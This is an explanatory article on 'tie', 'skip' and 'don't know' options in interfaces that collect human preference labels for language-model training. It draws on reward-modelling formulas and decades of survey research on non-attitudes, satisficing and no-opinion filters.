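# No-opinion options and abstention in preference labeling interfaces

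## What is a no-opinion option, and what can choosing it mean?

Preference labeling means asking a person, called an annotator, which of two or more AI responses is better. A model that does this job is called a model annotator. Companies and researchers use the answers to train language models to give responses that people prefer. A no-opinion option is any answer that doesn't name a winner, such as "tie", "both bad", "cannot compare", "don't know" or "skip". Some labeling interfaces offer several of these options. Others use a forced choice, where there is no such option and annotators must pick a response even if they have no preference.

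An annotator who chooses a no-opinion option such as "tie" may have read both responses closely and found them equally good, or may have read neither. The developer should treat these cases differently but can't tell them apart from the click alone.

### From a click to a trained model

A language model usually writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and an annotator reads them and clicks on one. If the annotator clicks on A, the software stores the prompt with A as the "chosen" response and B as the "rejected" one. Meta gathered over a million such records for the models in *Llama 2* (2023). Developers use the records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the chosen and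 rejected pairs without a separate reward model.

To turn clicks into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a is 2 and b is 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred response and B a 27% chance. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods that only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. During training, the penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty across all records.

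The two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a tie. Equal scores give 50% each, which predicts that half of all annotators will pick A and half will pick B, not that everyone will be indifferent. Later formulas add a third outcome, but the standard penalty needs a winner and a loser. For this reason, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on error-prone annotators, describes a method that discards any pair it estimates to be a tie. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), datasets of human preferences seldom allow annotators to express indifference, because such an answer seems to carry no useful information about the two responses.

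One early system treated two kinds of "no preference" as different data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Viewers could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two clips' scores together, and left the incomparable pairs out of the database.

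### What each option reports

| Answer | What the annotator reports |
|---|---|
| Tie | The responses are equally good, or too close to separate |
| Both bad | Neither response is acceptable |
| Cannot compare | The annotator has no way to rank this pair |
| Don't know | The annotator has no answer to give |
| Skip | Nothing about the responses; the annotator moves on |
| Strength rating | How much better one response is |
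| Confidence rating | How sure the annotator is of the judgment |

A tie is a judgment about the pair. "Cannot compare", "don't know" and "skip" are abstentions: the annotator declines to judge.

Unlike the other options, "both bad" describes absolute quality, and someone can find two responses bad and still think one is worse. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models can learn from comparisons in which every response is wrong, provided the labels are good. Meta's safety annotators for Llama 2 chose a preferred response and separately recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of that dataset. If annotators could have chosen "both bad" instead of a preferred response, Meta could have lost the preference in up to 35% of its safety pairs.

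Interfaces often combine answers that should be recorded separately. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a "tie" button for equally good responses, but a single "Both bad / cannot judge" button covered wrong responses, malformed responses, and items that nobody could judge reliably. Anyone who uses that data later cannot tell whether an annotator chose the button because both responses were wrong or because the question was unclear.

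The strength of a preference also gets confused with the annotator's confidence in it. An annotator can be certain that A is slightly better because B has a spelling mistake and is otherwise the same, or suspect that B is much better but be unable to check the deciding fact. Llama 2's annotators had to choose a response and then rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option combines a small difference with an uncertain judgment. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of those in the bottom category, which is close to chance. It is impossible to tell from the label how much of that drop comes from similar responses and how much from unsure annotators.

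An interface can ask about neutrality and uncertainty separately. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes an interface with one slider for how far the annotator supports a response and another for how far the annotator opposes it. Whatever remains of 100% counts as hesitation. In the guidelines, a neutral annotator might enter 40% support and 40% opposition, leaving 20% hesitation, while an uncertain one might enter 30% and 20%, leaving 50%. Most strength scales are simpler. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert compares a five-point scale, whose middle point is a tie, with the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no middle point and so still forces a choice.

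### Six reasons for the same click

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a brother who wants to borrow most of their savings and never repaid the last loan. Two responses both advise saying no. Response A is mostly about the brother and ends with a kind message to send him. Response B is mostly about the money, and suggests offering a smaller sum on written terms and explains when a court would enforce them. Six annotators are asked to read this pair, and all six click "no preference".

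One annotator chooses the no-opinion option because she cares whether the advice is sound and finds it equally sound in both responses. She would be content to see either one sent. The data collector should keep her answer and use it as a tie, because it is evidence that the two responses should have similar scores.

Another annotator suspects that one response is a little better overall but cannot tell which, even on a second reading. Two responses can be too close to tell apart without being equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a standard example of 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbors. If that made neighbors equally good, and equality carried along the row, the first cup would be exactly as good as the last, which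 is plainly false for someone who dislikes sweet coffee. This annotator's click means that the gap is small, not that it is zero. The collector can treat it as a tie for most purposes, but if small gaps matter, the pair needs more annotators or a narrower question.

A third annotator sees that A is more tactful and B is more practical, but has no way to weigh tact against practicality. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of this problem, using two responses to a question about how to get to campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second recommends a single way and stays within twelve words. If each of the first response's two merits has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has 0.15, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. When the instructions do not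 set the weights, there is no correct winner.

Here the collector would want a separate verdict on each quality. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. With separate verdicts, the collector can openly choose how to weight the qualities, or let the weights differ between users. Annotators are probably often torn like this, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists length, format and personal taste among the reasons annotators disagree, and one person can also feel pulled both ways on each of these.

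Model annotators can be worse at labeling such conflicts than at labeling equal pairs. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the correct verdict on every criterion, separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined", and a rule that any conflict between criteria must be labeled "underdetermined". With reasoning switched off or absent, the models labeled all 289 equal pairs correctly, but they broke the rule by naming a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In a related test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

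The fourth annotator does not know whether B is right about the law. B is much the better response if it is right, but could do harm if it is wrong. The collector should not record this click as a tie, because the true difference in quality may be large. The collector should send the pair to someone who knows the subject, or give the annotator a source to check.

An annotator may also abstain because she has never formed a view. She has not thought about whether a chatbot should attend first to the family or to the finances, and more legal knowledge would not change that. If forced to choose, she would make up an answer, as people do in surveys, and might give the opposite one next week. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A collector who wants existing opinions should treat her abstention as the correct answer and leave her out of the count for this pair. A collector who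 wants considered opinions should give her time, and perhaps the arguments on both sides, and then ask again.

An annotator who has labeled two hundred pairs in a day may stop reading and do just enough to get by, which survey researchers call satisficing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model careless labeling as a coin flip: the annotator judges some pairs carefully and chooses between the responses with equal probability on the rest. Christiano and colleagues had earlier assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Both models describe people picking a winner. If the interface has a "no preference" button, clicking it may take even less effort than picking at random, and careless labels would then show up as ties. The collector should discard these labels and review the annotators' workload and pay.

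The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences classifies missing preferences by how a person could form them. For the annotator who lacks legal knowledge, more information would lead to one particular preference. The annotator without a view could form any of several preferences, and nothing about her at present determines which. The annotator torn between tact and practicality may be unable to form a preference at all.

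Research on the problem does not always separate these either. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) put ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparable pairs into a single "non-binary" category. They want to know why annotators disagree because a developer could average the disagreement away as noise, train for different groups of users, or ask again, and the right response depends on the cause. A forced choice would have recorded a winner from each of the six annotators above, and the developer would not have known that anything was missing.

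### The small-improvement test

There is a simple way to check whether "no preference" means "equal". Improve one response slightly and ask again.

Suppose an annotator has no preference between responses A and B. Let A+ be A with one clumsy sentence rewritten, and suppose she agrees that A+ is better than A. If A and B were exactly equal to her, she should also prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not exactly equal to her.

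Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In the best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from Joseph Raz, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, thinks some such pairs are comparable because they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which is being "on a par".

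The test is open to three objections. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that it depends on transitivity, here the rule that whatever is better than A is also better than anything equal to A. Someone who insists that one option in every pair is better or the two are equal can reject that rule instead of accepting the argument's conclusion. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), objects that the result may only reflect vagueness in "better than". The legal scholar Donald Regan held that a fully rational person in this position should say only that she is uncertain.

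In preference labeling, the main rival to incomparability as an explanation is that people can't detect small differences. Suppose an annotator has a complete ranking in her head but notices only gaps of 1 point or more. Response A is worth 0 to her, B is worth 0.6 and A+ is worth 1.1. She sees that A+ is better than A, since the gap is 1.1, but she sees no difference between A and B (0.6) or between B and A+ (0.5). Someone who found B incomparable to both A and A+ would give the same answers.

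Even if A and B are exactly equal, an annotator may not prefer A+ to B if the comparison is hard enough. The improvement is easy to spot next to A, which differs from A+ in only one sentence, but it may be hard to notice next to B, which differs in every line. So the test rules out equality only if the annotator could have noticed the improvement when comparing A+ with B. Trying larger improvements would show how wide the range of "no preference" is, but not why it exists.

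The difference matters when the answers are used to train a reward model. If a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to one record of each comparison, with a tie counted as half a vote for each side, the best fit places B about 0.76 above A and A+ about 0.76 above B. This implies a 68% preference for B over A and for A+ over B, although the annotator had no preference in either comparison. The result is roughly fair for the annotator who only misses small gaps, because B does lie between the other two. For the annotator who cannot weigh tact against practicality, the reward model learns a ranking that he never held.

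## Do annotators give answers when they have no preference?

Survey researchers knew long before anyone labeled AI responses that people answer questions on subjects they have no opinion about. Much of the evidence goes back to an American study in which the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins. He estimated from voting records that the figure for members of Congress would be 90%.

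Converse had two reasons to doubt that people had changed their minds in the two years between surveys. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, notes that the overall split on each question barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Also, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

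### The coin-flipping model

Converse proposed that each question divides the public into people with a firm opinion, whose answers never change, and people with no opinion, who answer at random. If six people in twenty have a firm opinion and the other fourteen answer at random, seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by chance. Adding the six with firm opinions gives the observed thirteen.

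Converse tested this model using answers from three interviews. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Those who did not switch are a mixture of people with firm opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice, and Converse calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. On the power and housing question, the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Other questions fit the model less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing.

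According to Smith, the interviewers told people that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion" and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. The respondents Converse compared to coin-flippers had therefore claimed to have an opinion, so a no-opinion option evidently does not stop everyone without an opinion from giving an answer. Some people who took no side did have a view. In 1960, 53% of the answers that took no side were "no opinion", but 41% were "not sure, it depends".

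Converse recalled interviews in which people hinted or said outright that they were answering out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators with no preference have a simpler reason to answer when the interface won't advance without a choice.

### Vague minds, vague questions or mixed feelings

The close fit on power and housing does not prove that anyone was flipping coins. Suppose instead that everyone has a leaning and picks the side they lean toward 77.4% of the time. For 200 people, the two accounts predict the same results:

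| Result | 60 firm people and 140 coin-flippers | 200 people with a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in the first two interviews | 130 | 130 |
| Same side in all three interviews | 95 | 95 |
| Switched in the second interview, then stayed | 35 | 35 |
| Switched in the second interview, then switched back | 35 | 35 |

The match follows from arithmetic. When a question has only two sides, a person's three answers either all agree or split two to one, so as long as nobody's underlying leaning changes, the share of people who give the same answer in two interviews determines all the other numbers. Converse conceded in a footnote that other descriptions could fit, such as a group of people whom the question pulled equally in both directions. He thought it absurd that one question would leave some people certain and everyone else perfectly balanced. He also considered intermediate leanings unnecessary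 to explain the data, though that does not rule them out.

If annotators who seem to have no preference choose at random, their labels contain no information about the responses, and a developer loses nothing by dropping them. But if they have a weak preference, enough of their labels would reveal it.

Other researchers blamed the questions. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that people's true attitudes were very stable but that vague wording made their answers look unstable. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) summarizes the disagreement as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". Converse had partly anticipated the objection. He found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially steadier answers on it, though still not as steady as party loyalty. Bad wording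 should have confused these people too, so this is good evidence against blaming the questions alone, although people who know a subject may be better at guessing what a vague question means.

Zaller and Feldman offered a third explanation, that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever is on their mind. They used a survey that reached 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, with questions on a guaranteed standard of living, aid to Black Americans and government services. For half the sample, the interviewer read out each question and asked what came to mind before taking an answer. People made about four relevant comments per issue, and hardly anyone said they had no opinion. About 40% made comments on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so across both interviews.

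These people had thoughts about the issues, but asking them to talk about an issue may have created some of the conflict. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge this problem in earlier work that used long interviews. Answers to these three questions were also unusually stable, so the study had little instability to explain. The study's account fits an annotator who is torn between a tactful response and a practical one. She might choose the tactful response one day and the practical one another day, with a real reason each time.

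### Opinions about laws nobody knows

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by asking about something nobody could have an opinion on. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law that did not exist, and Smith reports that 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two very obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% gave opinions. So a substantial minority of people will give an opinion when asked, although most people in these studies did not.

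Many of these answers were not random. One of Schuman and Presser's questions was about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have guessed from the name that it would control inflation, and supported it because they wanted lower inflation rather than because they had an opinion on the act itself.

An annotator who cannot judge a piece of legal advice might always choose the longer or more confident response. Such guesses are harder to detect than random ones because she would probably give the same answer if asked again. Collecting labels from more people who use the same shortcut would not expose the problem either. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favor length or confidence.

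People who lack knowledge about an issue may still have a real opinion on it. In a 1956 study that Smith describes, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still had an opinion on the issue, depending on the term. Smith points out that someone who opposes minimum wages in principle can sensibly oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, an annotator can reject an insulting response without checking its facts.

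### Repeated ratings in AI feedback data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers have neglected this problem and should find out whether labels reflect preferences before working out how to combine them. The researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets that use scores out of 100. People score chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

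The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include reasonable differences. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and annotators are supposed to give different responses different scores. The denominator is also uncertain, because an appendix gives 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

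The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. In 106 comparisons, the annotator agreed and scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, yet all 106 count toward the 240.

The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 82 of 281 comparisons (29%), and by more than 30 in 47 (17%). One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a close paraphrase. But the test depends on the prompts being equivalent, and this paraphrase asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which an annotator could take for a legitimate engineering goal.

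### Four classes of response

The most direct evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four classes and suggested a different remedy for each.

| Class | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores | Suggested remedy |
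|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
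| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that insurrection leaders cannot be good people: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The 57% figure applies only to the sampled cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed. It does not show how common non-attitudes are in all AI feedback, or even in all inconsistent feedback. The researchers say their method cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. For example, someone with no preference who gives every greeting a 50 would not appear in the sample.

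The classes also depend on the researchers' judgment, since nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking. The researchers coded each case on several features, including whether a person could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, and then chose a class. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They classified none of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, contested values or set tasks that way. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their classes, but their coding rules would largely produce it whatever the annotators were thinking.

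The pattern also doesn't fit well with the paper's main argument that missing preferences matter most for judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concern greetings, thanks or facts. If annotators have no preference between two ways of saying hello, a developer can leave greetings out of the data. On questions about values, the researchers mostly found constructed preferences, which they consider weak but real evidence of what someone cares about. They accept that if an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable.

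### Do the inconsistent answers change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much each annotator's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts.

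Under this definition, an annotator who gives a score of 90 to every prompt about self-harm is consistent, while one who gives 20 to a request for safety information and 95 to a request for instructions is inconsistent, even though the second annotator may be reading more carefully.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers make the overall verdict more permissive, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error. That would be a serious problem for safety training, but the link between strictness and consistency may partly result from how consistency was measured. An annotator who rates every prompt on a sensitive theme as harmful will look both strict and consistent.

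In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The counts show that the verdict depends on which annotators the developer uses, but not that the removed answers reflected no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

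### From ratings to choices

Most preference labeling asks annotators to choose between two responses, and their choice can stay the same even when their scores change. An annotator might score A at 80 and B at 70 one week, then score them at 60 and 50 the next week because she is in a harsh mood, but she prefers A both times.

How often a choice would flip depends on how far apart the responses are. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the shift between an annotator's scores for similar items has a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve and the errors on the two responses are independent, a response that is really 30 points better would lose about 2% of the time, and one that is 5 points better would lose about 37% of the time. A forced choice would then be fairly reliable for clear differences and close to random for small ones, where annotators would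 be most likely to use a tie button.

The researchers similarly concede that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence makes it likely that some forced choices reflect no real preference, but does not show how many.

### Could it be inattention?

A bored annotator who moves the slider at random could also rate "Hello" 10 one day and 100 another. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, while age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict it, so it does not come from an identifiable group of bad annotators.

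These replies weaken the objection but do not refute it. The paper does not give separate figures for annotators who passed the checks, and passing a check shows only that an annotator was paying attention at that moment. Annotators are also probably least careful when an item seems trivial, and 18 of the 44 repeated cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges.

Critics could also argue that developers need only a better statistical model of annotator error, with separate settings for each person and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but reply that an uninformative answer needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Their reply is reasonable if someone can tell the two apart, which takes more than a single score or click.

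Response times might help separate inattention from a missing preference. In *The Shirking Model*, VanBeselaere (2004) assumes that survey respondents weigh the effort of answering against the reward, and give a poorly considered answer when the reward is too small. She used "no opinion" answers as one sign of low effort, but also used response times because some people choose "no opinion" after thinking hard. An annotator who spends two minutes on a pair and then picks at random has a different problem from one who picks after two seconds. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, which would help the first annotator report the problem, but the second could use it to finish sooner.

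## Does a "don't know" option remove empty answers or suppress real ones?

Suppose a survey asks whether people support or oppose a policy, and 15% choose "don't know" when that option is added. The option improves the data if those people had no opinion and would otherwise have made up an answer, but it loses real answers if they had an opinion and chose "don't know" to avoid working it out. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that some people will choose the option.

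Since the 1970s, survey researchers have tested whether a "don't know" option removes empty answers or suppresses real ones. They have mostly used split-ballot experiments, in which a random half of the sample gets the question with the option and the other half gets it without. A "tie" or "cannot compare" button in a labeling interface raises the same question.

### What each account predicts

In a hypothetical survey, 100 people answer a question about a policy, with no "don't know" option. Eighty have an opinion, and 56 of those (70%) support the policy. The other 20 have no opinion and pick a side at random, with even odds, which adds ten supporters and brings the total to 66%. If the survey adds the option and the 20 choose it, support among those who still answer rises to 70%. If people with opinions repeat their answer 90% of the time and those without repeat theirs 50% of the time,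 overall consistency also rises, from 82% to 90%.

Now suppose the 20 have opinions as firm as everyone else's, with the same 70–30 split, and choose "don't know" only to finish sooner. Support is 70% and consistency is 90% with or without the option, so the researcher loses a fifth of the answers for no benefit.

| Measure | If the option removes empty answers | If it suppresses real ones |
|---|---|---|
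| Consistency when the same people answer again | Rises | Stays the same |
| Correlation with related answers | Gets stronger | Stays the same |
| Balance of opinion among those who answer | Moves away from 50–50 | Stays the same |
| Who chooses the option | People who know little about the subject | People who are tired, hurried or find the task hard |

Each test can miss something. If real opinion is evenly divided, removing people who answer at random leaves it evenly divided. A consistency check does not identify people who guess the same way every time, like the respondents who supported the Monetary Control Act because of its name. A measure that appears unchanged may have changed by too little for the study to detect.

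### What floaters say when they have to answer

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the early experiments. Some of their questions had a filter, which asks people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. Adding a filter typically moved about a fifth of the sample to "don't know". Schuman and Presser called these people "floaters", because they give an opinion on the ordinary question but not on the filtered one. Removing floaters usually left the balance of opinion among the remaining respondents about the same, and it did not reliably strengthen correlations with other answers. This suggests that floaters' opinions are much like other people's. But Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) note in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that Schuman and Presser called their own understanding of floaters "rudimentary".

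In *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (1993), Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg used a Swedish survey to see how people who choose a no-opinion option would answer without one. The survey asked three questions about nuclear power. The first had a no-opinion option, which 15% of people chose. The two later questions did not, and only 3% and 4% of people left them unanswered. Most of those who chose the no-opinion option therefore gave an opinion later.

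People who had chosen "no opinion" gave later answers that were far from random. Their answers to the two later questions had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.82 among everyone else. The answers also correctly predicted their votes in a referendum on nuclear power 76% of the time, compared with 94% for everyone else. Random answers would have produced a correlation near zero and correct predictions about half the time.

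The figures would look roughly like this if half or slightly more of the "no opinion" group had opinions as solid as everyone else's and the rest were guessing, or if everyone in the group had weaker opinions. Either way, dropping the whole group would lose real information, and counting their answers equally with the others would add noise.

McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, tested whether no-opinion filters make answers more reliable. They ran split-ballot experiments in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, and found no general improvement.

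### Satisficing theory and the oil-spill vote

The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered an explanation for these results by applying the idea of satisficing to surveys. To give a considered answer, a person has to understand the question, search memory for relevant thoughts, combine them into a judgment and find the option that fits it. Someone who satisfices does these steps carelessly or skips some of them. Krosnick argued that people do this more when the question is hard, when they are less skilled at this kind of thinking and when they have little motivation. "Don't know" suits them because it takes no thought and is hard to challenge.

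Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, used nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether the option removes people who would otherwise answer at random. In one survey, they compared answers that the same people gave at different times. People who were offered the option but still answered were about as consistent as people who were never offered it. They should have been more consistent if the option had removed random answerers.

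Another survey described a program to prevent damage from oil spills and asked people whether they would vote for it at a stated price. The price varied between respondents, so the researchers could measure how much support fell as it rose. People who vote without thinking ignore the price, so removing them should make the remaining votes more sensitive to it. Offering a no-opinion option raised abstention from 4.7% to 17.2%, but the remaining votes were no more sensitive to price.

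In the telephone survey, the option raised abstention from 6% to 29%. The increase was greatest among less educated people and those who reported making little effort, and on questions late in the interview.

Of these three patterns, the effect of position is the best evidence for satisficing, because people get tired of answering over the course of an interview but don't lose their opinions. Less educated people may find it harder to work out an answer, but they may also be more likely to have no opinion on a policy, so the education result fits both accounts. Reported effort is ambiguous too, since someone with no opinion has little to think about and might truthfully report little effort.

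The researchers also found that people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. Secrecy may make satisficers feel freer to avoid the effort of forming an answer, but it may also make people with no opinion feel freer to admit it. Converse had met people who answered only out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant.

### What the simulation adds

None of the main results showed that the option improved the data, but Krosnick and colleagues might have missed a slight improvement if their study was too small.

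They addressed this with a simulation, replacing each "no opinion" response with a random answer and repeating the analysis. This shows what the data should look like if everyone who wants the option answers at random when it is missing. The random answers made the data worse, but the real answers from people who weren't offered the option did not. So the people who want the option cannot all be answering at random when it is missing.

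The simulation is less informative about a mixture of real and empty answers. In the oil-spill vote, the option attracted an extra 12.5 people in every 100, so about 13% of the votes cast without it came from people who would have used it. If all of them had voted at random, the effect of price would have been about 13% weaker. If only a third had, it would have been about 4% weaker, which a survey of ordinary size would probably miss. Krosnick and colleagues have good evidence that the option loses some meaningful opinions, but a sizable minority of the answers it removes could still be empty.

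Sensitivity to price doesn't prove that someone has an opinion, either. A person who has never thought about oil spills could vote by a rule such as "yes if it costs less than $50". That vote would depend on the price but show little about how much the person values a clean coast. Economists might still accept it as a real preference, because people often buy things by rules like this.

Elkjær and Wlezien report that many survey organizations leave out "don't know" based on the 2002 paper. The General Social Survey in the United States has no "don't know" option on attitude questions when people fill in the survey themselves, but it allows them to skip questions.

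### The skip button that nobody used

Krosnick and colleagues collected their data face to face and by telephone around 1990. Their interviewers could accept "I don't know" even if it wasn't on the list. Elkjær and Wlezien studied what happens online, where most polling now takes place. In late 2022 they surveyed 4,810 Americans from Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies.

The researchers asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects ranging from abortion and the minimum wage to capital gains tax. A random half also had "don't know" at the bottom of each list of answers. The researchers told both halves, before they agreed to take part, that they could skip any question. People who gave an opinion then rated how sure they were of it. At the end, everyone answered five factual questions to measure their knowledge of politics.

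With "don't know" on the list, people gave no opinion 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). Without it, they skipped 10 times out of 19,240. This gap suggests that skipping is not a substitute for "don't know".

A Dutch experiment had found the same thing ten years earlier. Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions*, gave 5,728 members of an online panel one of four versions of the same 14 questions:

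| Version | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Question text and answer list both mention "don't know" | 16% |
| Answer list includes "don't know" | 14% |
| No "don't know", but people can skip | 1% |
| Forced choice | 0% |

The instructions at the start told people that they could skip. Van de Maat suggests that they may still not have known, because this panel does not normally allow skipping. The American respondents also hardly ever skipped, so this panel's usual rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People probably treat a list of answers as a request to choose one, which makes a low skip rate poor evidence that they have opinions.

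Missing opinions may be harder to detect in online surveys than in interviews. Elkjær and Wlezien note that in a large collection of mostly telephone surveys, a median of about 4% of people answered "don't know", even though few of the surveys offered that option.

Abstention in both experiments varied greatly by subject. In the United States, 38.5% abstained on whether to keep the federal estate tax (a tax on inherited wealth), 20% on capital gains tax, and about 6% on the minimum wage. In the Dutch version with "don't know" in the answer list, 35% abstained on whether the United Nations has too little power and 4% on euthanasia.

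### Unsure is not the same as empty

Elkjær and Wlezien argue that confidence ratings can separate the two accounts. If a "don't know" option removes people who have no opinion or an uncertain one, those who still answer should be more confident on average. They argue that satisficing theory gives no reason to expect this.

Confidence did rise, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The rise was only 0.07 on the minimum wage, where few people abstained, but 0.6 on the estate tax. On a scale from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"), average confidence in estate tax answers went from 3.0 without the option to 3.39 with it.

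If the option changed who answered but not how confident the remaining respondents were, these figures imply that the 38.5% who chose "don't know" would have had an average confidence of about 2.4, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". People who knew they were guessing should have rated themselves closer to 1.

The confidence result shows that unsure people choose "don't know", but they may still have a preference to report. A person with a weak preference is also unsure of it, and has an extra reason to choose the option that takes less effort. Gilljam and Granberg's respondents would probably have said they were unsure of their answers, yet those answers still predicted most of their votes.

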